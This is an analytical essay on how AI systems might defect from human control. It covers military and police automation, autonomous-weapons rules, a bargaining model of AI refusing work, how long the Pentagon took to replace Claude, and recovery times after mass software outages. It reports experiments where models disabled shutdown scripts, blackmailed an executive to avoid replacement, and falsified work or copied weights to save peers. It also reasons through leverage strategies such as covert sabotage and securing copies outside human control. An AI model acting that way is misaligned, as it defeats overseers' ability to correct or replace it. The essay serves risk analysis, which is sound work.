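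On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots in every service (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A later memo sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for the command's first operational capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

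The command may delegate less to AI than its name suggests. The memo describes the command's mission as building large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, which may still have human operators, and Hegseth also announced new career paths for the people who will work with them. That could change quickly, though, given the increase in proposed spending. CSIS reports that the Pentagon's existing group for autonomous warfare began in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the budget request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion, or 240 times as much.

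CSIS also complains that the US Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps are each building their own software to coordinate their forces. It recommends a single shared layer with AI at its core and capacity for millions of simultaneous data feeds. This would probably make the services better at fighting a war. But a flaw in one service's software need not exist in another's, so sharing a layer would remove an accidental protection against common-cause failure.

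Police have delegated less to AI than armed forces have. Police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018, and many other US departments have followed. The drones often arrive before officers do, and a remote pilot supervises or flies them. Police also use AI to read number plates, compare faces and draft reports from body-camera recordings. These tools influence whom officers stop and what they believe about a scene, but officers make the arrests. Police have occasionally used robots to apply deadly force. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives carried by a robot that officers drove by remote control.

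AI already does enough work in armies and police forces that it could withhold information or distort advice. It could disrupt many orders, but it could seldom block every channel to the people who carry them out. Very few weapons could use force on their own.

### The American rules on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This version, which took effect on 25 January 2023, also covers weapons with less autonomy and includes guidelines for reducing the probability and consequences of failures. Senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

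The directive requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force, according to the Department of Defense's summary. It does not require a human to approve every attack, though people often describe it that way. Human judgment could mean deciding when and where to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. The directive also does not ban any particular kind of weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported when the revised version came out.

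The directive's wording may soon change, if it has not already, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 (NSPM-11) told the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. That is the right aim for preventing defection, but the president or general in Forethought's first route to a coup would also want weapons that always respect the chain of command.

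CSIS argues that an update to the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons should include software that selects targets and directs weapons, since an attack may begin there. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) thinks the definitions need only an update, though he agrees that people use the term in conflicting ways. CSIS's approach is better for addressing correlated defection, because a rule that covers only the drone leaves out the software that could mislead its pilot. Even CSIS's broader definition might miss a system like GenAI.mil, which directs no weapons but could influence the officers who do.

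### Whether the remaining people would be enough

The most obvious reply is that armies still consist mainly of human soldiers. In 2026 this reply is convincing, because an AI system that took over every autonomous weapon in the world would face millions of armed people. Steckler's account of his company's locked and offline weapons also supports it.

Forethought argues that a coup doesn't require a whole army, because a few battalions have often been enough when other forces stayed out of the way. This argument only partly applies to AI systems that obey nobody. Other units often stay out because they would accept whoever wins, and soldiers who would accept a new general might well fight an AI system. The systems would have to keep those soldiers confused for a long time, or automate far more of the army than a human plotter would need to.

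It is less certain how long human soldiers will remain in the majority. Steckler expects militaries to replace their equipment slowly, which is reasonable for ships and helicopters. But drones came to dominate strikes in Ukraine within about four years of Russia's full-scale invasion, and an army can buy a million drones without retiring any tanks. The number of soldiers could then be a poor guide to who controls most of the force.

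A second reply, that machines depend on people for maintenance and supply, is also strong for now. Suppose, for illustration, that a defecting force has 10,000 drones and loses 5% of those remaining each day to breakdowns and combat. Without replacements, it would have about 2,100 left after a month. Small attack drones usually destroy themselves when they hit a target, so a force of them would run out sooner. People who held the factories, fuel and spare parts could wait for the force to run down, if they could survive that long without whatever else the AI systems controlled.

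However, logistics is one of the first military jobs that robots are taking over. Ukraine's robots still need people to load, repair and drive them, so they are a long way from supplying an army on their own. But if AI systems also ran the warehouses and factories, as they do in Christiano's scenario, this reply would be much weaker.

Rival states provide another kind of protection. If AI systems took over one country's forces, other countries would still have theirs, probably running different software, and would probably have some desire to intervene. They might instead use the chance to attack, or do nothing for fear of starting a war. Rivalry also pushes every state to automate, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, so it could help create the conditions for such a takeover. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might therefore benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep people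 in control of their weapons, even if it distrusts those people.

Buying from several AI developers would create a similar division within one country's forces, though the US military has fewer to choose from since it began removing Anthropic's models from its systems. Forethought recommends using several developers, together with a remote off-switch that works by fixed rules and does not depend on how the AI has learned to behave. The switch would help against both coups and defection, but it would need a communications link that the AI did not control. The armed forces would also have to guard the switch closely, because an enemy who found it could disarm them.

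Finally, governments keep humans in charge of nuclear launch decisions. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, a US Senate committee approved language that would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If this became law and the armed forces followed it, it would rule out the simplest way for an AI system to start a nuclear war.

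Banning AI from making nuclear launch decisions does not necessarily keep it out of the systems that inform them. Fujimoto and Benz report that the Pentagon's strategy for connecting data across its forces gives AI a central role and includes nuclear command and communications among its priorities. They imagine an AI system that steers its operators toward a strike while showing them reassuring records of every safety check.

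In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system misread sunlight on clouds as five incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was supposed to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he called it a false alarm, partly because he distrusted the system and partly because the attack it reported looked odd to him. A capable AI system trying to cause a launch would presumably report a more convincing attack.

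## Refusing to work as a source of power

AI systems could put pressure on people without using weapons, by refusing to do essential work. Human workers have long done the same by striking. The employer loses something every day the strike continues, and at some point may lose less by giving in than by holding out.

### A simple bargaining model

How much the refusers can win depends mostly on four quantities:

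- L, the other side's loss for each day without the work
- R, the number of days it needs to replace the refusers
- S, the number of days the refusers can stay out
- B, the other side's buffer time

If the employer waits, the stoppage ends when the replacements arrive or when the refusers can't hold out any longer, whichever comes first. Waiting therefore costs about

L × min(R, S)

plus the cost of the replacements if it needs them. As long as the employer can survive the wait, that is the most it should concede to end the stoppage on the first day. If B is shorter than both R and S, the employer is ruined before the stoppage ends, and the refusers can demand almost anything that is less bad than ruin.

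Suppose the crane operators at a port go on strike. The port loses $2 million a day, needs 30 days to train new operators and could survive 60 days without any. The strikers have savings for 20 days. Waiting them out would cost the port 20 × $2 million, or $40 million, so it has reason to concede up to that much. Savings for 30 days or more would raise the figure to $60 million but no higher, because the new operators would start on day 30. But if the port could survive for only 10 days, its owner might give up nearly the whole value of the business to get the cranes moving.

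The formula puts an upper limit on the settlement but does not predict it. An employer may reject a cheap deal for fear of inviting more demands. The daily loss usually grows as stocks run out and shrinks if replacements arrive gradually.

### Three strikes

On 13 March 1920, a brigade of right-wing soldiers marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor. The army's leaders refused to fire on the brigade, so the elected government fled. Social Democratic leaders and the trade unions called a general strike, which as many as 12 million people joined. Berlin's trains, gas and electricity largely stopped. Many senior officials ignored Kapp's instructions, and the central bank refused to release money to him. He gave up on 17 March.

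Kapp had more armed men in Berlin than his opponents did, but his buffer time was only days, because a usurper has to show quickly that he can govern. He also had no second civil service to replace the one on strike. The strike was not the only reason the coup failed, since most of the army had not joined it and some of the troops in Berlin turned against it.

The unions stayed on strike for several more days to get promises from the government they had rescued. The defence minister lost his job, but the government let most of the other promises lapse once people were back at work.

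In May 1974, the Ulster Workers' Council, a group of Protestant trade unionists, called a strike against Northern Ireland's new government, in which Protestant and Catholic parties shared power. Many people went to work on the first day, but the council's supporters at Ballylumford, the largest power station, cut its output enough to black out homes and close factories. The British army told ministers that it could not run the power stations without the engineers. When soldiers took over petrol stations to distribute fuel, the council threatened to cut off electricity completely. The government collapsed the next day, two weeks after the strike began.

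In the 1974 Ulster Workers' Council strike, a small number of power workers mattered more than a much larger number of shipyard workers, because the rest of the economy depended on them and nobody could replace them in time. They could also choose how much harm to do, and they left enough electricity on to avoid turning their own supporters against them. But the strike was not purely a refusal to work, since paramilitary groups blocked roads and threatened people who tried to reach their jobs. The government was also already weak, because opponents of power-sharing had won 11 of Northern Ireland's 12 seats in the British parliament that February.

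The American air traffic controllers were about as hard to replace as the Ulster engineers, but their strike failed. Around 13,000 of them walked out on 3 August 1981, although the law forbade federal employees to strike. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then dismissed more than 11,000. The Federal Aviation Administration had prepared for a strike. It cut the number of flights and staffed the control towers with supervisors, non-striking controllers and several hundred military controllers. Most flights were soon running again, though the agency needed years to train a full workforce.

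The controllers had leverage only until the government could run a tolerable service, which took days. Replacing them all took years, but that didn't help them much because L was small once the service was running. R should therefore mean the time until the loss becomes bearable, which an employer with a plan can make much shorter.

### How AI systems differ from strikers

AI systems need no wages, so they could refuse to work without running out of savings. They do need electricity and hardware, which people own and can switch off. But switching off a system that has already stopped working does not restart the work. People would still need a replacement, as they did after dismissing the striking air traffic controllers.

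Copies of one model might also be more united than human strikers. Roughly a quarter of the American controllers stayed at work, and the government built its emergency service partly around them. If every copy of a model refuses for the same reason, there may be none left to run such a service. But the similarity between copies also helps people, because a developer that finds a fix can apply it to every copy, which no government could have done with 13,000 controllers. The developer can retrain the model, return to an earlier version or let customers switch to another model.

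Each of these remedies can fail. Retraining a model that refuses openly might teach it to refuse in less visible ways, such as working slowly or pretending a task is too hard. An earlier version may have the same unintended aim if that aim arose early in training. A different model must be tested and given access to the right records and tools before it can take over.

It is also hard to see how AI systems could enforce a deal, such as one to keep them in service or loosen their restrictions. People could agree, install a replacement and then break the agreement, and the AI systems could not sue. Germany's unions had a similar problem in 1920, even though they could threaten to strike again. An AI system that foresaw this risk would have reason to demand something people could not take back, such as copies of itself on hardware outside human control. It might instead try to seize power without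 bargaining, or wait until it could.

An AI system with leverage might sometimes not need to make demands, because its users would make them. In June 2026, US officials ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). Within days, more than 30 people from industry and universities had signed a letter calling for access to be restored. They cited international competition and the need to fix weaknesses in computer networks (Kelley, 2026, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*). People can still withdraw a leading model very quickly, but they soon face pressure to bring it back.

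### When the substitutes refuse too

Replacement works only if the replacements are willing to do the job. The American government would have been in a much worse position in 1981 if the military controllers had refused as well.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a port can survive for 60 days without its AI systems and needs 30 days to install a new model, so it has time to try two. If each has an independent 20% chance of refusing, the chance that both refuse is 4%. If that 20% comes entirely from a flaw that all available models share, the chance that both refuse is 20%, and trying ten models would not lower that chance. In the second case R has no upper limit, so the refusers' power depends only on how long they and the port can last.

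Substitutes might also refuse without sharing a flaw with the first group, either because they expect that group to win or because they want the same concession. But a substitute that takes the job gets the role and whatever influence comes with it, so misaligned systems with rival aims would be tempted to break each other's strikes. People could add to the temptation by promising the job to the first system that did it properly.

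If the refusing systems also run the software that loads and connects new models, people have to get control of that software before they can install willing substitutes. This is another reason to keep software operations, which had the most leverage in the earlier ranking, separate from the services that depend on them.

### How long the Pentagon took to replace Claude

In 2026 the US military set out to remove one company's AI models from all its systems after a contract dispute between the company and the government. No AI system had refused to work, but the effort to remove the models gives a rough measure of R in a large organisation.

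Anthropic's Claude was the first leading AI model on classified US government networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic's terms ruled out using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept all lawful uses by 27 February. It refused, and he designated it a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says he made the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

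The Pentagon found companies willing to replace Anthropic more easily than it could install their models. By April, generals were "suddenly" telephoning small AI companies, according to Stone's *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026), which suggests that they had previously ignored or barely known these companies. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Military suppliers also had to remove Anthropic's products. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors until 1 September to find and remove them all.

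On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that all work on the Maven targeting system had moved months earlier. He spoke 188 days after the removal order, so by his own account the Pentagon had missed its 180-day limit by at least a week.

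Michael also admitted that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", whatever one thought of the dispute. He said he worried that the model might fall behind its rivals. Sole reliance also gives a refuser the most power, because R then includes the time needed to find, approve and test a second supplier.

The quality of the replacements is harder to judge. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both, but he had a strong incentive to present the change as a success. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, but mainly blamed the government's tools, which did not let users build agents or connect AI to their email.

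Toh and Mullins (2026) were more doubtful than Michael. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, published on 26 October, they wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and cited press reports that it was struggling to remove Claude from its most important systems. Those reports date from March, so Michael's figure is probably the better guide to September, but it is one official's estimate, and the last 10% may be the hardest.

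No later official figure seems to have appeared by early December, and the legal dispute was still open. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in the summer, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought the court probably would. A win would let the military buy Claude again but would not require it to.

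About half a year for 90% is a useful figure, but replacement could be faster or slower in a real refusal. Claude could keep working while the Pentagon replaced it, so the daily loss was small and nobody had to hurry. In an emergency, officials would presumably have accepted a worse model within days, much as the aviation agency accepted fewer flights. On the other hand, Claude did nothing to slow its removal, and several other developers wanted the contract. If they had all insisted on Anthropic's terms, the Pentagon would have had to accept those terms, manage without leading models or force a company to comply.

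One company's refusal had already failed to stop the same military project. In 2018, Google withdrew from Project Maven, the programme that produced today's platform, after thousands of its employees protested. Toh and Mullins note that Palantir, a data analytics company, quickly took over the contract.

Palantir may now be harder to replace than any AI developer. It owns the Maven platform. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Croxton (2026) quotes an official who said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems. The Pentagon can change the AI models inside Maven fairly easily because the platform stays the same. If the platform itself stopped working, the military would have to revive the older systems or build something new.

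### Chinese models in American companies

Replacement takes longer if nobody knows where the models are. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The report warns that removing such models once they are established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

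The chairs' foreword is less definite about how long replacement takes. In it, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) uses "years" and "billions" to describe earlier Chinese technology, such as the Huawei equipment that Congress paid $5 billion to remove from telephone networks, and argues that AI is following the same pattern. The Committee says that replacing adapted versions of AI models "can take months of work". It considers these versions much harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

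The estimates of months per product and years for a whole economy are compatible. The Pentagon's experience fits the first reasonably well, while the second is a forecast from politicians who want to discourage the use of these models. One of their recommendations, an AI bill of materials that lists the models inside a product, would shorten R regardless of the models' country of origin.

Open weights also change who can refuse. An American developer can cut off a customer who uses its models over the internet, but a Chinese developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy that an American company already runs on its own computers. It can only withhold future models, and the chairs say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones. A downloaded model could still refuse to work because of its own unintended aims, and the developer might not help the user.

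### Evidence of refusal by AI models

AI models refuse requests every day, mostly because their developers trained them to decline harmful ones. In August 2025, Anthropic began letting some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. Ending a conversation gives a model almost no bargaining power, since the user can start a new one in seconds.

Several experiments have found models resisting shutdown or replacement, which is closer to defection. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they had finished. Some models disabled the script, in certain versions of the test up to 97% of the time, and some did so even when the instructions told them to allow the shutdown. They seem to have done it largely to finish their work, so the results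 are weak evidence that models would refuse to work.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested behavior closer to bargaining. It gave 16 models from several developers control of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and models from OpenAI and xAI did so in 80%. The scenario deliberately left the models few other options, and their leverage came from a secret, not from work that people needed. But because models from different developers resorted to blackmail, replacing one with another would often not have prevented it.

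The most relevant evidence on replacement comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), in which Yujin Potter and colleagues tested whether models would protect other models. They told each model about its past dealings with another AI system, then gave it a task that would lead to that system's shutdown. Without being asked, some models falsified their work, changed settings to prevent the shutdown, or copied the other system's weights to preserve them. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown almost every time when the other system had been cooperative, and 15% of the time when it had not. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, and sometimes argued to the user that the shutdown would be unethical.

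The situations were staged, and the models may have been playing the part that the story suggested. None of them withheld useful work to win a concession. Even so, a company replacing an AI system that refuses to work would be unwise to let another AI system manage the changeover unsupervised. An open objection like Claude Haiku's would delay the changeover somewhat, but a model that quietly sabotaged it could make R much longer before anybody noticed.

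## What mass software outages show about recovery

If AI systems refuse to work, the damage depends largely on how long people need to get the work done another way. Mass software outages provide some evidence of repair times, because one fault stops many systems at once and engineers have to restore them while customers wait. The outages described here were accidental, so they show how fast people recover when nothing is trying to stop them.

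### How the faults spread

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the innermost part of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a small file of new rules for spotting attacks. One rule told the software to check a 21st piece of information, but the software had only 20. More than 8 million Windows machines began crashing and restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Microsoft put the number at 8.5 million.

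CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why testing missed the error. Every test rule, and every rule in the four earlier updates, accepted any value in the 21st field, so those updates worked without the software ever having to read that field. The company also sent the new rule file to everyone at once instead of in stages. Customers could choose to stay a version behind on the main program, but not on the rule files.

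In July 2022, Rogers ran all its mobile, home telephone and internet services in Canada over one core network. During an upgrade of that network, staff tidying up configuration files deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the central routers. The routers had no overload protection and crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, including emergency calls and some electronic payments.

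Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecommunications regulator, traces the mistake partly to an algorithm that scored the risk of each change. Rogers had first rated the seven-phase upgrade as high risk. After the early phases went well, the algorithm rated the sixth as low risk, so that change didn't require laboratory testing or senior approval.

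Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, ran three copies of the program that updated the address records for its DynamoDB database, so that the work would continue if one failed. On the night of 19 October 2025, one copy fell behind and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. A second copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted that old list. This left DynamoDB with no address, and engineers had to restore it because none of the copies could (AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the full sequence). Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, and PPC Land reported that 142 were affected. This failure could not have happened with a single copy, so the redundancy meant to prevent outages made this one possible.

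Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. On 18 November 2025, a database change more than doubled the size of a file that its machine-learning model uses to distinguish bots from human visitors. The file exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software that routes traffic. Cloudflare (2025) explained that it sends a new version of this file to its entire network every few minutes to respond quickly to new bots, and the bad file spread just as quickly. According to ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring service, the outage affected both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a customer who paid for both in case one failed could have lost both through a supplier it had never dealt with.

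### How long recovery took

The times in this table run from the start of each outage.

| Outage | Cause found | Main recovery | Full recovery | Good version to restore | Site visits | Repair blocked by the failure itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Within 78 minutes | Almost 6 days (over 97% of machines online) | Almost 11 days (about 99%) | Yes | Often | Yes, crashed machines could not fetch the fix |
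| Rogers | About 14 hours | Gradual | 26 hours | Yes, but staff did not know which change to undo | Yes | Yes, for network access and staff phones |
| AWS | 50 minutes | Under 3 hours for the database | 14.5 hours, or 28 for some customers | Yes for the addresses, no for the backlog | None reported | Yes, for some internal tools |
| Cloudflare | About 2 hours 20 minutes | 3 hours 10 minutes | 5 hours 45 minutes | Yes | None reported | Partly, since most customers could not log in |

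The CrowdStrike percentages make the repair look more complete than it was. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) compares the number of Windows machines online with the number a week earlier, and that count includes all the machines that never crashed. If the update had crashed a fifth of all the machines (an invented figure), 97% online would mean that 15% of the crashed machines were still down after almost six days. The last percentage point matters less, because the count normally varies by about that much from week to week.

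### Where the time went

Knowing the cause was only of limited help. CrowdStrike withdrew the bad file after 78 minutes, which protected every machine that had been switched off until then. But a machine that had already crashed usually could not stay on long enough to download a correction. Somebody had to start it in a recovery mode and delete the file, often in person, and an encrypted machine also needed a recovery key.

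If each repair took a technician 15 minutes, repairing 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours, or more than five eight-hour days for 50,000 technicians. The repair time and number of technicians are illustrative, but the calculation shows why a simple repair can take a week when every company needs it at once. CrowdStrike sped up the work by introducing automated methods on the fourth day.

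At Rogers, diagnosis took more than half of the 26 hours. Engineers could not at first read the error logs on the failed routers, and the company had made several changes that night, so it was hard to know which to reverse. At Cloudflare, the outage looked like an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again. A change had reached only part of the database, so every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down at the same time by coincidence, which made some of the engineers more suspicious. They lost time as a result, which suggests that deliberate deception could also delay recovery.

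AWS found its fault quickly and corrected the addresses less than two hours later, then spent nearly twelve more hours dealing with the consequences. The software that manages its physical servers has to renew a lease with each one every few minutes. Leases expired while the database was unreachable, and when it came back, the software tried to renew them all. The queue was so long that renewals timed out before finishing and had to be queued again.

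In a hypothetical outage, 100,000 servers need renewals and the software can handle 100 a second, so clearing the queue takes 1,000 seconds. If each attempt expires after 300 seconds, most attempts fail and have to start again, and the queue may never clear. When AWS faced this kind of backlog, it had no set procedure. Its engineers held back new work and restarted some of the managing computers, which took until 5:28 a.m. Later, automatic health checks began taking healthy equipment out of service, and engineers had to switch that automation off too.

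The same CrowdStrike update hit Delta and American Airlines, but their recoveries differed greatly. American was close to normal by the end of the weekend, while Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Delta's chief executive said staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Even after many computers were working again, the software that matches crews to flights could not keep up with the backlog of changes, so Delta had planes and crews but could not work out which crews should fly which planes.

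It is hard to tell how much of this was Delta's own doing. Microsoft suggested that Delta had neglected to modernise its systems. Delta denied this and said that it relied on Microsoft and CrowdStrike more heavily than its rivals did. If so, the same update may have done it more damage. The AWS outage offers a cleaner comparison. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those copies throughout, though updates to them were delayed, while customers with tables only in Virginia had to wait.

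### Repair tools that need repairing

Rogers had a separate system for reaching its equipment remotely, but it ran over the core network that had failed, so staff had to travel to the routers. Staff also used Rogers phones and internet, so the people managing the emergency could hardly talk to each other in the early hours, and the company had to send them SIM cards from competing networks.

This is a circular dependence, in which repairing a system requires the system itself. The other outages had milder versions. AWS had to repair some of its internal tools before it could continue the main repair, and many customers could not sign in or open a support case. Most of Cloudflare's customers could not log in to the dashboard that controls their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare product that was down. Some companies hit by the CrowdStrike update kept their recovery keys on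 Windows servers that had also crashed.

The dependencies between repairs matter as much as the difficulty of each repair. Suppose three services have failed and each takes a day to repair. If the repairs are independent, all three services are back after one day. If the second needs the first, and the third needs the second, recovery takes three days. If the first also needs the third, no repair can begin until somebody finds a way around the loop. Rogers staff did this by travelling in a van and using a competitor's phone.

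Companies can remove these loops once they know about them. Rogers has since built a separate management network and given its emergency staff backup connections from other suppliers. But such loops are easy to miss while everything works, and AI may add new ones. An engineer who normally diagnoses faults with Claude or ChatGPT could have lost both during the Cloudflare outage. If AI agents write most of a company's repair scripts and no employee understands them, the company will depend on AI systems to repair its AI systems.

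### The outages of 2026

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed across much of the world, along with Teams and many other services. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage reached 74 countries. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to a hidden defect that made servers stop responding under heavy load. Three ordinary events then coincided: maintenance reduced capacity, traffic from Teams moved to the email servers, and North America reached its daily peak. As servers dropped out, the service automatically redistributed their traffic, which presumably pushed the remaining servers closer to failing.

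The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026 affected customers for 23 hours and 50 minutes, and Microsoft declared the incident resolved about 12 hours later, after clearing the backlog of email (365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*). Recovery was uneven, and Redmond (2026) wrote in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* that his own email started to arrive again after nearly 18 hours.

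The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide after its communications network became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct planes between airports. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the stop began at about 3:30 p.m. and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. The contractor, L3Harris (2026), found that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent change from copper to fibre had made this worse, until a flood of messages overwhelmed the network. On 30 November, L3Harris was still waiting for a permanent software change from the router's manufacturer. Engineers had planes flying again within five hours using a temporary remedy, which shows that a service can resume well before the underlying fault is repaired.

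JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages within the same week, and US officials saw no sign that the outages were linked. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) suggests that they were probably unconnected but may share underlying weaknesses. One possible shared weakness is the rush to install security patches. AI tools have recently found serious flaws in widely used software, and the director of national intelligence said that patching one set of them had left some NSA systems unable to restart (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). If thousands of organisations hurry to patch in the same few weeks, their failures can coincide even when they run different software.

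None of the largest outages seems to have started with an AI agent, and Microsoft ruled this out for its own. In *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, Haranas (2026) mainly blames software bugs, hardware limits and cooling, although the list includes several failures of Anthropic's Claude in August and one of Google's Gemini. The closest case to an agent-caused outage was small. In December 2025, an AWS tool for tracking costs went down for 13 hours in part of China after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed the engineers for giving it too much access. Either way, an AI system with real authority did its job badly, and people fixed the problem within a day.

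### Two readings of the record

One reason for optimism is that people repaired every one of these failures, mostly within a day or so and in the worst case within two weeks. They had never seen these faults before, and they often relied on crude means such as borrowed phones and visits to thousands of machines. CrowdStrike learned from its outage and now releases its rule files in stages and lets customers delay them. AWS turned off the faulty address automation in every region until it could be corrected, and its customers kept their database, so the company could take back at least that delegated job.

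These outages were arguably easy cases for recovery. When Cloudflare stopped producing the bad file and replaced it with an old one, no adversary tried to restore the bad one. Most of the world also kept working. The 8.5 million machines that CrowdStrike crashed were less than 1% of all Windows computers, and the technicians who repaired them had electricity, telephones and food. Rogers could borrow SIM cards only because its competitors' networks were up. Many people also knew how the systems worked, which is less certain after years of delegation to AI. Some of these conditions are weaker or absent in cyberattacks and grid blackouts.

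Past outages support the optimistic view of recovery from a shared malfunction. If a faulty update caused AI systems to fail across many companies, and people still had control of the machines and a good earlier version, the record suggests that recovery would take hours or days, with the longest delays where somebody had to visit the equipment. Recovery from a malfunction in several industries at once would take longer, but I know of no outage that gives a sound basis for estimating how much longer.

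Fast repair isn't enough when people can go without a service only very briefly. During the Microsoft outage, a German theme-park hotel did not receive its chlorine warnings, and 15 guests were injured (Okunytė, 2026, *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital*). Restoring email in one hour instead of 24 might not have helped them. The average restoration time can therefore look reassuring even when nearly all the harm comes from outages in the few services that people cannot lose for even a few minutes.

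These recovery times are best read as a rough minimum for defection. An open refusal might be quicker to diagnose than the Rogers router failure, since it would be obvious which systems had stopped. But engineers would still have to reach the machines, restore a working system and clear the backlog, and an AI system trying to prolong the outage could interfere with each step. Circular dependence would cause almost the same problem as in an accidental outage, because engineers who cannot log in cannot make repairs, whether or not the lockout was deliberate.

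The idea of a good earlier version is the hardest part of software recovery to apply to AI systems. Cloudflare engineers knew the old file was good because websites loaded again, and airline staff knew a computer was repaired when it started. A misaligned AI system that had gone back to work would pass the same test, so people could restore the service in an afternoon without being able to tell whether they had removed the cause.

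## Lost manual skills and failures that cannot be repaired

People who no longer trust an AI system, even after it has resumed operating, need a manual way to run the service. Manual fallbacks tend to deteriorate when nobody uses them for years.

### How a manual fallback wears away

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined industrial plants where machines did the routine work and human operators took over when something went wrong. The operators therefore got little practice at running the process themselves. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments. Operators who are out of practice tend to overshoot, and then can't easily tell whether the machinery or their last adjustment caused the problem. They also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something is already wrong.

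They also need to know what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.

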